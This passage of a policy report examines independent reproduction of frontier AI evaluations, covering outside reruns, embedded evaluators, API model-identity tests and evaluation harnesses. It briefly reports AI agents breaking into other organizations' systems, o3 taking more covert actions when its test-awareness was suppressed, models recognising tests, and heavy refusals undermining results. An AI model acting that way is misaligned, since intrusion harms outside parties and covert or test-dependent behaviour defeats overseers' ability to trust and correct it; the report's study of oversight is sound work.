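| Methodology review (confirmatory) | Examine the design without running it | Tests that measure the wrong skill or leave gaps | Misses errors that appear only when the test runs |
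| Holistic review (confirmatory) | Follow the argument from the results to the safety conclusion | Weak inferences and unstated assumptions | Relies on the developer's documents |
| Robustness assessment | Apply their own tests or attacks | Conclusions that depend on the developer's methods | A different result is hard to explain |

The Forum's "replication testing" is what ACM now calls reproduction, and the Forum's robustness assessments are closer to what ACM calls replication. This difference in wording could mislead a regulator. A developer that reports "independent testing" may mean that outsiders confirmed its scores, or that they ran different tests without trying to confirm those scores.

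OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes much of the outside testing it commissions as open-ended work in which outside teams apply their own methods. For GPT-5, these teams tested long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. Their results can support or undermine OpenAI's conclusions about risk, but they don't show whether another team could reproduce OpenAI's own scores.

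The Forum's members sometimes hire outsiders simply for their expertise or to add staff during busy periods. This can greatly improve an evaluation, but it isn't an independent check, because the outsiders help produce the result.

The depth of an assessment matters as well as its purpose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four assurance levels that show how much an auditor had to trust the company. The first, a time-limited audit of a particular system, matches the best current practice. At the second, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues think neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

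### What developers promise in writing

Most large developers have published safety frameworks that set out how they will identify and limit severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these documents against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion covers third-party replication of the developer's capability evaluations, and another covers whether outsiders vet the test protocols.

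| Developer | Replication by third parties | Vetting of protocols by third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 10% |
| Amazon | 25% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% |
| Meta | 10% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 0% |
| xAI | 10% | 0% |
| G42 | 0% | 25% |
| Magic | 0% | 25% |
| Nvidia | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% |

The median score for replication is 10%, and even Anthropic and OpenAI leave outside involvement to their own discretion. All 12 developers scored 0% on a related criterion, committing to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. Without that commitment, a company could allow only favourable replications to be published, which could give a misleading picture.

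These scores measure written commitments, and a developer may do more than it promises. OpenAI scored 25%, but in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) it listed the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers it had worked with. Scoring also involves judgment, so the difference between 10% and 25% doesn't mean much. The zeros are more informative because they usually mean that the framework contains nothing on the subject, which leaves the developer free to drop outside testing whenever a release is urgent.

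### Outside reruns so far

A well-known failure to reproduce a developer's score involved OpenAI's o3 model. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems on which no other model had scored above 2%. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got a score of about 10%.

Chance can't explain a gap that large. OpenAI had used a set of 180 problems and Epoch AI a later set of 290. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

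√(0.25 × 0.75 / 180 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 290) ≈ 3.7 points

and the gap of 15 points is about four times that. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness or more computing power, or that the different problems might be responsible. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 in December, then reported that the public o3 was a different model, tuned for use in products. (Epoch AI later corrected errors in many FrontierMath problems, which could have affected both scores.)

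OpenAI's original chart also included a lower score, close to Epoch AI's, for a run with less computing power. The 25% score may therefore have been accurate for the system OpenAI tested in December, but customers never got that system. Epoch AI's rerun showed that the score was a poor guide to the product, though it didn't refute OpenAI's claim.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its outside safety testers received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates for release. Results from an early version may not apply to the released one, so a report should specify which version each tester had.

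In July 2026, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores for GLM-5.2 on two benchmarks. It ran the downloaded weights with Z.ai's recommended settings, which avoided most of the problems in the o3 case. But CAISI was using the scores to check its own installation, so the match is weaker evidence than a rerun by a team that didn't know the published scores.

Even a successful rerun can be misleading. Rerunning the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for V4 Pro might have confirmed every score without showing how much weaker the model looked on CAISI's own suite.

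Government institutes have also run tests together. In the first exercise, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A larger group tested agents in July 2025. One strand covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and another covered hacking. The participants focused more on learning how to test agents than on how well the models did. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes a later meeting in San Diego, where companies and members of the group worked on shared practices for automated tests.

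Joint exercises are good at exposing vague instructions, because several teams have to follow the same ones. They are worse at exposing a flawed method, since the teams agree on the method beforehand and will all make the same mistake.

In the summer of 2025, according to OpenAI, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published the results. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Anthropic's models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made more false statements. Counting only false statements would favour Anthropic's models, while counting only correct answers might favour OpenAI's.

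This exchange was closer to a robustness assessment than a reproduction because neither company tried to reproduce the other's published scores, which was part of its value. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, Anthropic argued that designing such scenarios involves too many choices for any single team to explore. Competitors have the staff and computing power for this work and little reason to be lenient. However, they may be too harsh, or they may go easy on each other if both expect to repeat the exercise.

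### Whether a release should wait for a second result

Some of these cases suggest a rule that developers shouldn't release a model on the strength of a result that nobody else has reproduced or replicated. The argument has five premises:

1. Developers rely on reassuring test results when they release models, and they can't always undo a release. A company can withdraw a model from its API, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded.
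2. A careful team can get a wrong result without noticing, as METR did with its time horizons.
3. Developers gain from reassuring results, so they may look harder for mistakes in alarming ones.
4. A second team would catch a useful share of these mistakes.
5. The harm this would prevent is greater than the cost of waiting.

Outsiders often can't check for themselves what AI companies report about their models. Holz's *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*, discusses recent cases in which research models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organizations' systems. The companies disclosed the incidents, but nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened.

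There is less evidence for the fourth premise. The Frontier Model Forum reports that replication often reveals errors in the original software or an unexpected sensitivity to prompts, but it gives no count. A second team will also miss any flaw it shares with the first.

The rule should cover only reassuring results. If one team finds that a model can help build a weapon, waiting for a second team before adding safeguards would expose people to the danger in the meantime. A false alarm usually wastes some time and money, which is less serious than the deaths that false reassurance could cause.

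The fifth premise is the most contested, and a rough calculation shows why. Let p be the chance that a reassuring result is badly wrong, q the chance that a second team would discover this, and L the harm from releasing the model by mistake. Waiting is worthwhile if

p × q × L > cost of the second test and the delay

If p is 5%, q is 50% and L is $1 billion, the second test is worth up to $25 million. Computing costs are much smaller. Even the most expensive ARC-AGI-3 run of Astra in ARC Prize's comparison cost about $50,000. But a month's delay could easily cost a large developer more than $25 million in sales. If L were $100 billion, a month's delay would be easy to justify.

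Evaluators already struggle to finish a single assessment in time, as SecureBio did with Astra. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that short deadlines and limited access and information can make these evaluations less rigorous. Outside evaluators could start earlier in a model's development, but the version they test may differ from the final one, as with o3. They could do most of the work on an early version and repeat only the decisive tests on the final model.

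Rerunning every evaluation would take a lot of staff time and computing power, as the Frontier Model Forum points out. It says assessors more commonly focus on results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold. This is sensible, but a close result may need more than a rerun. Suppose a company adds safeguards at a score of 20%, and its model scores 18% with a standard error of 3 points. With no other information, the chance that the true score is 20% or more is about 25%. If a second team also gets 18% on a separate, equally large set of tasks, the chance falls only to about 17%. The teams would need many more tasks to settle the matter, or the company could add the safeguards at a lower score.

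The Forum says that few organizations can do this work rigorously and securely, and Brundage and colleagues call for their number to grow quickly. If regulators required replication for every release now, evaluators might rush the work or turn some developers away. The shortage is a good reason to start with the most capable models, but not to abandon the requirement, since evaluators will find it easier to hire if they expect steady demand.

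**Confidentiality.** A full reproduction may require attack methods, unreleased models or trade secrets. Companies also fear that evaluators could take information to competitors, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict terms. This answer is convincing for trade secrets but less convincing for tests that could help someone build a weapon, because a leak could hurt people outside the company and very few evaluators may be able to store the material safely.

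These objections are strong enough to reject a rule that covers every result, but they don't rule out a narrower one. If a model would be too dangerous to release without a particular reassuring result, someone outside the company should reproduce that result or test the same claim in another way. For models far from any danger threshold, the Forum thinks targeted confirmation may be enough, and a review of the methods would cost much less than a rerun.

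A replication is only as trustworthy as the people who produce it, and evaluators often depend on developers for access and sometimes for money. The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* reports that some evaluators worry about losing API access if they speak out. It also criticizes the movement of staff between developers and evaluators, but one reader replied that expertise is rare and that the fear of losing access is the better criticism. The reader has a point, since a former employee may be willing to criticize a company, while an evaluator who loses access can't do the work at all. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

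### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Later that month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary document at the White House. NPR reports that it includes a promise to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator on safety practices.

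Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why outside evaluators want to work inside AI companies. Until recently, these evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such a test could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models, which testing the model alone does not reveal.

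More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published six days after Altman's pledge. It sets five conditions:

- **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control. AI companies do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and do not make payment depend on the findings.
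- **Several viewpoints.** Companies take in more than one evaluation organization and let them explain where they disagree.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and evidence. Companies may redact only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security, privacy or intellectual property.
- **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators have safeguards against hostile lawsuits and can count on their funding even if the findings are unflattering.
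- **Access.** Evaluators can use the same relevant systems, data and tools as senior employees who do comparable work, and can talk to staff in private.

An early trial met only some of these conditions. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. The Straits Times reports that they could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but only under escort and on OpenAI's devices. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators weren't allowed to reveal what it had removed. OpenAI said it had since fixed the weaknesses the evaluators found in the safeguards it was using, but they hadn't checked the fixes.

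Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make sure that the new access produces useful results. OpenAI's trial illustrates the title's point. Two researchers saw a great deal in three weeks, but outsiders have only a summary. For access to produce evidence, evaluators have to state what they tested, how they tested it and what would have counted as a failure. Someone else also has to be able to check the work, even if only another evaluator under the same confidentiality rules.

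On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

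Apollo's terms are better than those of the summer trial. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that six Apollo researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask them to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can reveal that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

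These terms still give Apollo less access than employees have. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to. OpenAI can also withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they do not fulfil Altman's pledge.

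He also doubts that Goodfire's role counts as independent evaluation. OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may do excellent work under this arrangement, but its role would be closer to the extra expertise in the Frontier Model Forum's scheme than to an outside check.

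By the end of November 2026, OpenAI had given several outside groups deeper access than most evaluators have ever had, though mostly to study different questions. Apollo and METR overlap because both study models that act against their developers' intentions. Each of the other questions has only one evaluator, and nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the work.

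## Testing through public APIs and deeper access to models

Anyone with an account can test a released model through its public API. To rerun a published test, they need the tasks, the harness, the settings and money for tokens. They don't need the developer's permission or help, and the developer has little control over what they publish. This is presumably why the Code of Practice accepts the use of public APIs as evidence of reproducibility.

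The main weakness of testing through a public API is that users request a model by name but can't see which model wrote the text they get back. When Epoch AI tested o3, the public version was not the model OpenAI had tested for its published score.

### What can go wrong with a rerun

The model may have changed since the first test. Many providers offer "pinned" versions that should stay the same, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) points out that users have no practical way to verify this. The provider may install new software or chips, retrain the model to resist a new attack, or save money with a quantized version, which stores the parameters less precisely. The system prompt can change too. Altered system prompts reached users of the Grok chatbot on X three times in 2025.

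Once a developer retires a model version, nobody outside the company can rerun a test on it. Charnock and colleagues therefore want outsiders to keep access to a model after newer ones replace it. Otherwise, a second team can only rescore the first team's transcripts, if that team kept them.

Refusals can make a rerun useless, as in the hacking exercises where Claude Fable 5 scored 0%. A provider can also tighten its safety filters between two tests, so a score may fall even though the model's abilities haven't changed. Some APIs return at most a summary of the model's reasoning, which could hide signs that the model suspected it was being tested, like those Apollo found in GPT-5.5.

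Rate limits and costs restrict large tests. In the earlier example, a second team needed about 1,500 questions to detect a gap of 3 points. With a limit of 50 requests a day, that would take a month, and the model might change in the meantime. Agent tests can be expensive. Ten attempts at "The Last Ones" of 100 million tokens each would use a billion tokens. *KBF* (2026), a paper on identifying models, lists 16 commercial endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model) that charged $0.05 to $5 per million input tokens. If every token were billed at those input prices, the test would cost $50 to $5,000 before any discounts, and output tokens normally cost more.

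### Terms of use and safe harbours

Tests for dangerous behaviour look a lot like misuse. A researcher who sends hundreds of harmful requests to measure how often a model refuses may break the provider's terms of use and lose the account halfway through. Researchers have proposed two protections for good-faith research, known as safe harbours. A legal safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue over the research, and a technical one is a promise not to suspend accounts for it.

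Many speakers at a 2024 workshop supported more legal and technical protection, according to Freedom to Tinker, a Princeton University blog. Software security already has legal protections and reporting systems for people who find flaws. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind, who used to test software for weaknesses, told the workshop that AI lacked such norms. A flaw that affects a model's API, for example, also affects every company that builds on that API, and it's unclear whom the researcher should tell.

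A safe harbour needs a way to distinguish researchers from attackers. If the company decides who counts as a researcher, it can exclude its critics, but if anyone can claim the protection, so can people seeking harmful answers. An independent body could vet applicants instead, though someone would have to pay for it.

A safe harbour also wouldn't remove the filters. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives vetted security researchers more permissive models. But *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the think tank RUSI, points out that the programme covers only cybersecurity.

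### Checking which model an API serves

An outsider can check an API by comparing its answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. The user sends the same prompts to both sources several times and calculates a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

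Here y and y′ are two answers from the trusted copy to the same prompt, z and z′ are two answers from the API, and E is the average. The function k measures how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues used the share of positions where both answers have the same token. Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match in 20% of positions on average, two from the API in 21%, and one of each in 19%. The distance is then 0.20 + 0.21 − 2 × 0.19 = 0.03. If both sources served the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

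To find out whether a distance of 0.03 could be due to chance, the user can shuffle all the answers into two random groups and recalculate the distance, perhaps a thousand times. If the real distance is larger than 99% of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered, using 25 prompts and about ten answers to each. In the median case, the test detected quantization or watermarking (hidden patterns that mark a text as AI-written) 77% of the time. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit parameters.

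"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights at both 16-bit and 32-bit precision. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Co-author Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

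A failed test means the API's answers are different, but they may be just as good. On a coding benchmark, the distance between two providers' answers was only moderately related to the gap in their accuracy (R² = 0.39). A second team could therefore reproduce a benchmark score on an API that fails the test.

### Newer tests

Chauvin and colleagues developed a cheaper test for monitoring an API continuously. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the likeliest tokens. These vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers average them over several requests and calculate

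S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾|

where āᵢ⁽¹⁾ and āᵢ⁽²⁾ are the average log probabilities of token i in two periods, and n is the number of tokens. Shuffling again shows whether S is larger than chance would explain. In experiments on small open-weight models, the test could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

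Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months. At six of the ten providers, they detected between 0.8 and 2.2 likely changes per endpoint a year. If changes happen at random and average one a year, an endpoint has about a 39% chance (1 − e^(−0.5)) of changing at least once in the six months between a test and its rerun. The method can't distinguish a new model from a new chip, so many of these changes may be harmless. It also works only on endpoints that return log probabilities, which were 23% of those on the routing service OpenRouter.

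Dishonest providers are harder to catch. According to *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), they can evade detection by quantizing the model, substituting another model at random, or treating benchmark questions differently from ordinary requests. Fingerprinting methods, which identify a model from its characteristic answers, also miss quantized versions.

*API-TAIL* (2026) is a method for detecting providers that send only some requests to a cheaper model. Honest providers differ in their temperatures and default system prompts, which shift all the answers a little. The method first adjusts for this shift and then counts the answers that still look improbable for the claimed model.

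All these tests need a reference to compare against, which for a closed model is normally the developer's own API. Outsiders can therefore detect that a reseller is serving the wrong model, or that the developer's API has changed from one month to the next, but they can't show that the developer's API serves the model described in the system card.

### Unofficial resellers

Some researchers use unofficial resellers instead of the official API, because OpenAI's is not directly available in China, Russia or Iran, and its prices are high for many students. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 of these "shadow APIs" in the code of 187 papers, 116 of which peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted. In their initial sample from two 2024 conferences, 21 of the 92 projects that used language model APIs relied on a shadow API.

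In an audit of 24 endpoints from three resellers, 11 failed a fingerprint test and three more differed substantially from the official models. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's API but only about 37% through the resellers.

Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint matching another model suggests a swap but does not prove it, and that an unstable service could also lower a score. In either case, a team that uses the official API will probably fail to reproduce the result. Four of the 17 services have since closed, so nobody can repeat the original experiments through them.

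Papers should therefore name the provider as well as the model. Even legitimate routing services may pass a request to a second provider when the first is unavailable. *KBF* fixed the provider of each reference model in its tests and switched off this fallback.

### Identifying a model by its hash

A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one bit of the file almost certainly changes the code. With reproducible software builds, anyone can build a program from its source code and check that the result has the same hash as the official download. One proposal would extend this practice to AI models in three steps:

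1. The developer includes a hash in the name of every version it releases.
2. It runs the tests for the system card in a trusted execution environment, protected hardware that can certify which software it ran, and keeps complete transcripts.
3. It deposits an identical copy of the system and commits to a schedule for revealing it, for example once public models have overtaken it on every risk the developer tracks. Outsiders can then check the hash and replay the tests.

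A hash alone wouldn't help customers much, because they can't see the files behind an API. Until the developer reveals the copy, customers would need a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a given answer. Such proofs may be impractical for large models. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 method that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition model. Replaying the tests would also require slower, deterministic calculations like those Thinking Machines tried.

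The hash would have to cover the system prompt and safety filters as well as the weights, or the developer could change the product without changing its name. Still, publishing a hash takes almost no effort, and it commits the developer to a particular version, so a court or regulator that later obtains the model can check whether the hash matches.

### Open-weight models

Downloaded weights don't change, so a second team can archive them and rerun a test years later. The team can also switch off safeguards, read the model's reasoning and study its internals without asking anyone.

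However, a model's weights don't fully determine its answers. The 11 endpoints that failed Gao and colleagues' test were all supposed to serve models that anyone could download. In one coding test, a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B produced nonsense such as "simulation" followed by a string of exclamation marks. Large models are also hard to run privately, and in 2024 most users had to rely on a hosting company for Llama 3.1 405B. An evaluation of an open-weight model should therefore report the numerical precision, the serving software and the host.

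Open-weight models can also help with reproducing tests of closed ones. If a team evaluates an open-weight model alongside a closed one, a second team can start by reproducing the open-weight model's score. If the scores match, the second team's tasks, harness and grader probably work, and a different score for the closed model is more likely to come from that model or its API. The second team could still have the wrong settings for the closed model.

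### Safety claims that customers can't check

For some safety claims, the public version is the right one to test. If a company publishes the harmful requests it used to measure refusals, customers can send the same requests and count the refusals. But many claims are about versions that customers can't get, or depend on information they can't see.

| Claim | Why a public API is not enough | What a second team needs |
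|---|---|---|
| The model lacked a dangerous skill in tests before release | The released model may be different | The exact version tested |
| The model lacks the skill even without safeguards | Refusals and filters can hide the skill | A version trained not to refuse, with filters off |
| The model did not suspect a test | The API may hide the reasoning | Raw reasoning and perhaps internal activity |
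| Fine-tuning does not unlock the skill | The provider may not allow fine-tuning on harmful data | Unrestricted fine-tuning |
| The model behaves well when researchers suppress its awareness of the test | Customers can't change the model's internals | The same tools for changing them |

### Three levels of access

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed describing outside evaluators' access by what they can do with the model, what the company tells them and how much time they get. With black-box access, evaluators can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds fine-tuning and some internal information, such as log probabilities. White-box access includes the model's activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) and gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would affect its output.

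The researchers combine these dimensions into three access levels (AL):

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with raw reasoning, versions trained not to refuse, and filters that evaluators can switch off | System prompt, topics in the training data, safeguards and their performance | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
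| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, log probabilities, control of sampling and the filters' responses | Adds evaluation methods and settings | At least 20 business days | Large gains in capability |
| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients and full access to the filters | Adds details of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Release decisions that depend on the results |

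Even AL1 gives more access than an ordinary customer has. Charnock and colleagues think developers could already offer AL2 without serious security risks. They match the three levels to the Code's terms "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative", but acknowledge that the Code can be read in other ways.

Evaluation reports should state both their access level and the specific access the evaluators had, so that a second team can see whether its own access is comparable. The level alone is ambiguous because papers define it differently. Hurel and colleagues adopt the same three levels as Charnock and colleagues but put raw reasoning and system prompts in AL2 rather than AL1.

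Under Appendix 3.4 of the Code, giving evaluation teams at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. Teams should also receive, where appropriate, the system prompt, training data, test sets and past results, along with the model's reasoning, activations and gradients. The phrase "where appropriate" leaves companies a lot of discretion. It's also debatable which evaluators the appendix covers. Apollo Research describes the access to internals as a rule for in-house evaluators, while Charnock and colleagues apply the appendix to outside evaluators too.

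In 2025, outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious problems, because they usually lack the time to rerun failed tests or design new ones. Log probabilities can partly offset the short testing period by reducing random variation, so that evaluators need fewer runs. The drawback of a longer test is that the developer has more time to change the model before release.

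### The case for access to model internals

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, argues that evaluators can no longer rule out deception from a model's outputs alone. In a joint project with OpenAI, researchers edited o3's written reasoning. When they removed passages about being tested, the share of runs with covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in another comparison, the share fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Customers can't repeat this experiment, because a standard API doesn't let them edit the reasoning.

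Reading the model's reasoning may not be enough either. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview mentioned being tested in 0.8% of cases, but an analysis of its activations found signs that it recognized the test in 6.5%. An evaluator who saw only the text would have missed most of these cases. Activation analyses can be wrong, so the true figure may be higher or lower.

Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to at least a model's raw reasoning, activations, fine-tuning and versions with fewer safeguards. It also wants them to have the same access as the AI company's own evaluators, unless the company can show that outsiders don't need it. Apollo would benefit from such a rule, but the rule also follows from the idea of reproducibility. If a company obtained a result by suppressing the model's awareness of the test, others can reproduce that result only if they can suppress that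 awareness too.

Deeper access to a model can make a result more informative, but fewer people can then check that result. Evaluators could publish any part of the test that works through the public API, so that others can at least confirm that part.

### Security objections and safeguards

Companies worry that evaluators could leak or misuse what they see. Hurel and colleagues, whose report had Google's support, consulted 39 experts and identified seven risks. Outsiders could steal the model, learn enough to build a similar one, tamper with it or bypass its safeguards. Sensitive information could also leak by accident, attackers could steal an evaluator's login details, and access could continue after the work ends.

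The experts considered permission to change a model's internals to be the most dangerous kind of access. Even ordinary queries carry some risk, because a competitor could train a copy of the model on its answers. The researchers describe their ratings as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical.

In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights were then leaked on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The leak is a good argument against handing out weights, but evaluators can study a model's internals without a copy. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes "de facto white-box" access, which lets evaluators run any analysis without copying the parameters. Tlaie and Farrell would prefer evaluations at the company's offices but considered these unfeasible in 2025. OpenAI has since let outside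 evaluators work at its offices under escort.

Hurel and colleagues propose technical, procedural and contractual safeguards for each risk. These are some of them:

| Risk | Technical | Procedural | Contractual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Secure environments that block exports | Session logs and staff screening | Duty to destroy data |
| Bypassed safeguards | Isolated fine-tuning | Limited testing periods | Rules for disclosing flaws |
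| Stolen login details | Multifactor authentication and hardware keys | Monitoring for unusual activity | Duty to report breaches |
| Access that continues too long | Automatic expiry | Regular checks | Fixed end dates |

They also suggest safe-harbour clauses for good-faith research. These clauses would protect invited evaluators but not members of the public who test a model on their own.

Some of these safeguards conflict with reproducibility. If the duty to destroy data covers transcripts, nobody can rescore them later. If access expires automatically, evaluators can't rerun a disputed test. Session logs could also reveal secret test questions to the developer, despite the Code's limits on storing them.

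Contracts could reduce these conflicts. They could have a trusted third party hold the transcripts, and require the developer to archive the exact version it supplied and reopen access when someone disputes a result. The developer would have to pay to store old models and keep them usable, but this probably costs little compared with training them.

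## Shared tools, logs and reporting standards

A second team with the right model still needs the software that ran the test, called the harness. If the team writes its own from a description in a paper, small differences can change the score a lot. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Meta's LLaMA 65B, which has reported MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 because the evaluations used different harnesses.

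Shared software removes much of this problem because both teams can run the same code. It can also save a full record of each run, so outsiders can check parts of a result without running the model. But testers still decide what to publish, and several organizations have written standards for that.

### How Inspect works

The UK AI Security Institute develops Inspect together with Meridian Labs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* guide lists over 200 ready-made evaluations and built-in support for more than 20 model providers. In Inspect, a "task" is a whole evaluation, and a "sample" is a single question or challenge. The guide's capture-the-flag example has these parts:

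| Part | Purpose | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Supplies the samples and the correct answers | Challenge prompts, files and flags |
| Solver | Produces an answer, through one request to the model or a full agent | A ReAct agent with a prompt, two tools and three submissions |
| Scorer | Marks the answer | Correct if the submission contains the flag |
| Sandbox | Isolates the agent's commands from the tester's computer | A Docker container |
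| Limits | Stop runs that go on too long | 30 messages |

A short file of code defines all of this. A second team with the file and the dataset can run the same evaluation with one command. The team can also change one part and keep the rest, for example by swapping the ReAct agent for Claude Code. That makes it much easier to find out whether a gap between two scores comes from the harness.

However, the file relies on Inspect's defaults, which are easy to overlook. One of Inspect's scorers uses a language model to judge whether an answer matches the correct one. Unless the user names a grader, the model under test grades its own answers. Two models tested with the same file would then have different graders, and the more lenient model could score higher without answering more questions correctly. A report should therefore name the grader and the version of Inspect, even if the team publishes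 its code.

### EleutherAI's harness

The research group EleutherAI maintains an older tool, the Language Model Evaluation Harness (lm-eval). Its developers, Biderman and colleagues, have most experience with multiple-choice tests. Each benchmark in lm-eval has a configuration file with a default prompt, which users can change by editing one line. Researchers can describe their set-up by sharing this file and naming the version of lm-eval they used.

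A shared version also means that only one team has to deal with a benchmark's quirks. For instance, almost every question in the ARC science benchmark has four options, but one has five. Teams writing their own code could each handle that question differently.

When people disagree about how to run a benchmark, lm-eval gives priority to the procedure that model developers use. Biderman and colleagues explain that many developers don't let others test the models described in their reports, so outsiders have to copy the developers' method to get comparable scores. This is practical, but it gives companies a lot of influence over how their own models are tested.

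Inspect writes a log for every run, while lm-eval saves the model's answers only if the user turns on a setting. A team that forgets to do so may have to repeat the whole run to answer a simple question about the results.

### What others can check from a log

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files*, an Inspect log contains the evaluation's name, the model, the solvers, the generation settings, token use and any errors. For each sample, it contains the input, output, correct answer and score. A second team can use this file to recalculate the average and its standard error, or to run a paired test, which needs question-level results.

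Inspect can also grade saved answers again. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Workflow* gives an example where four language models grade the same answers. By default, Inspect keeps the old scores alongside the new ones, so readers can see how much the scores depend on the grader.

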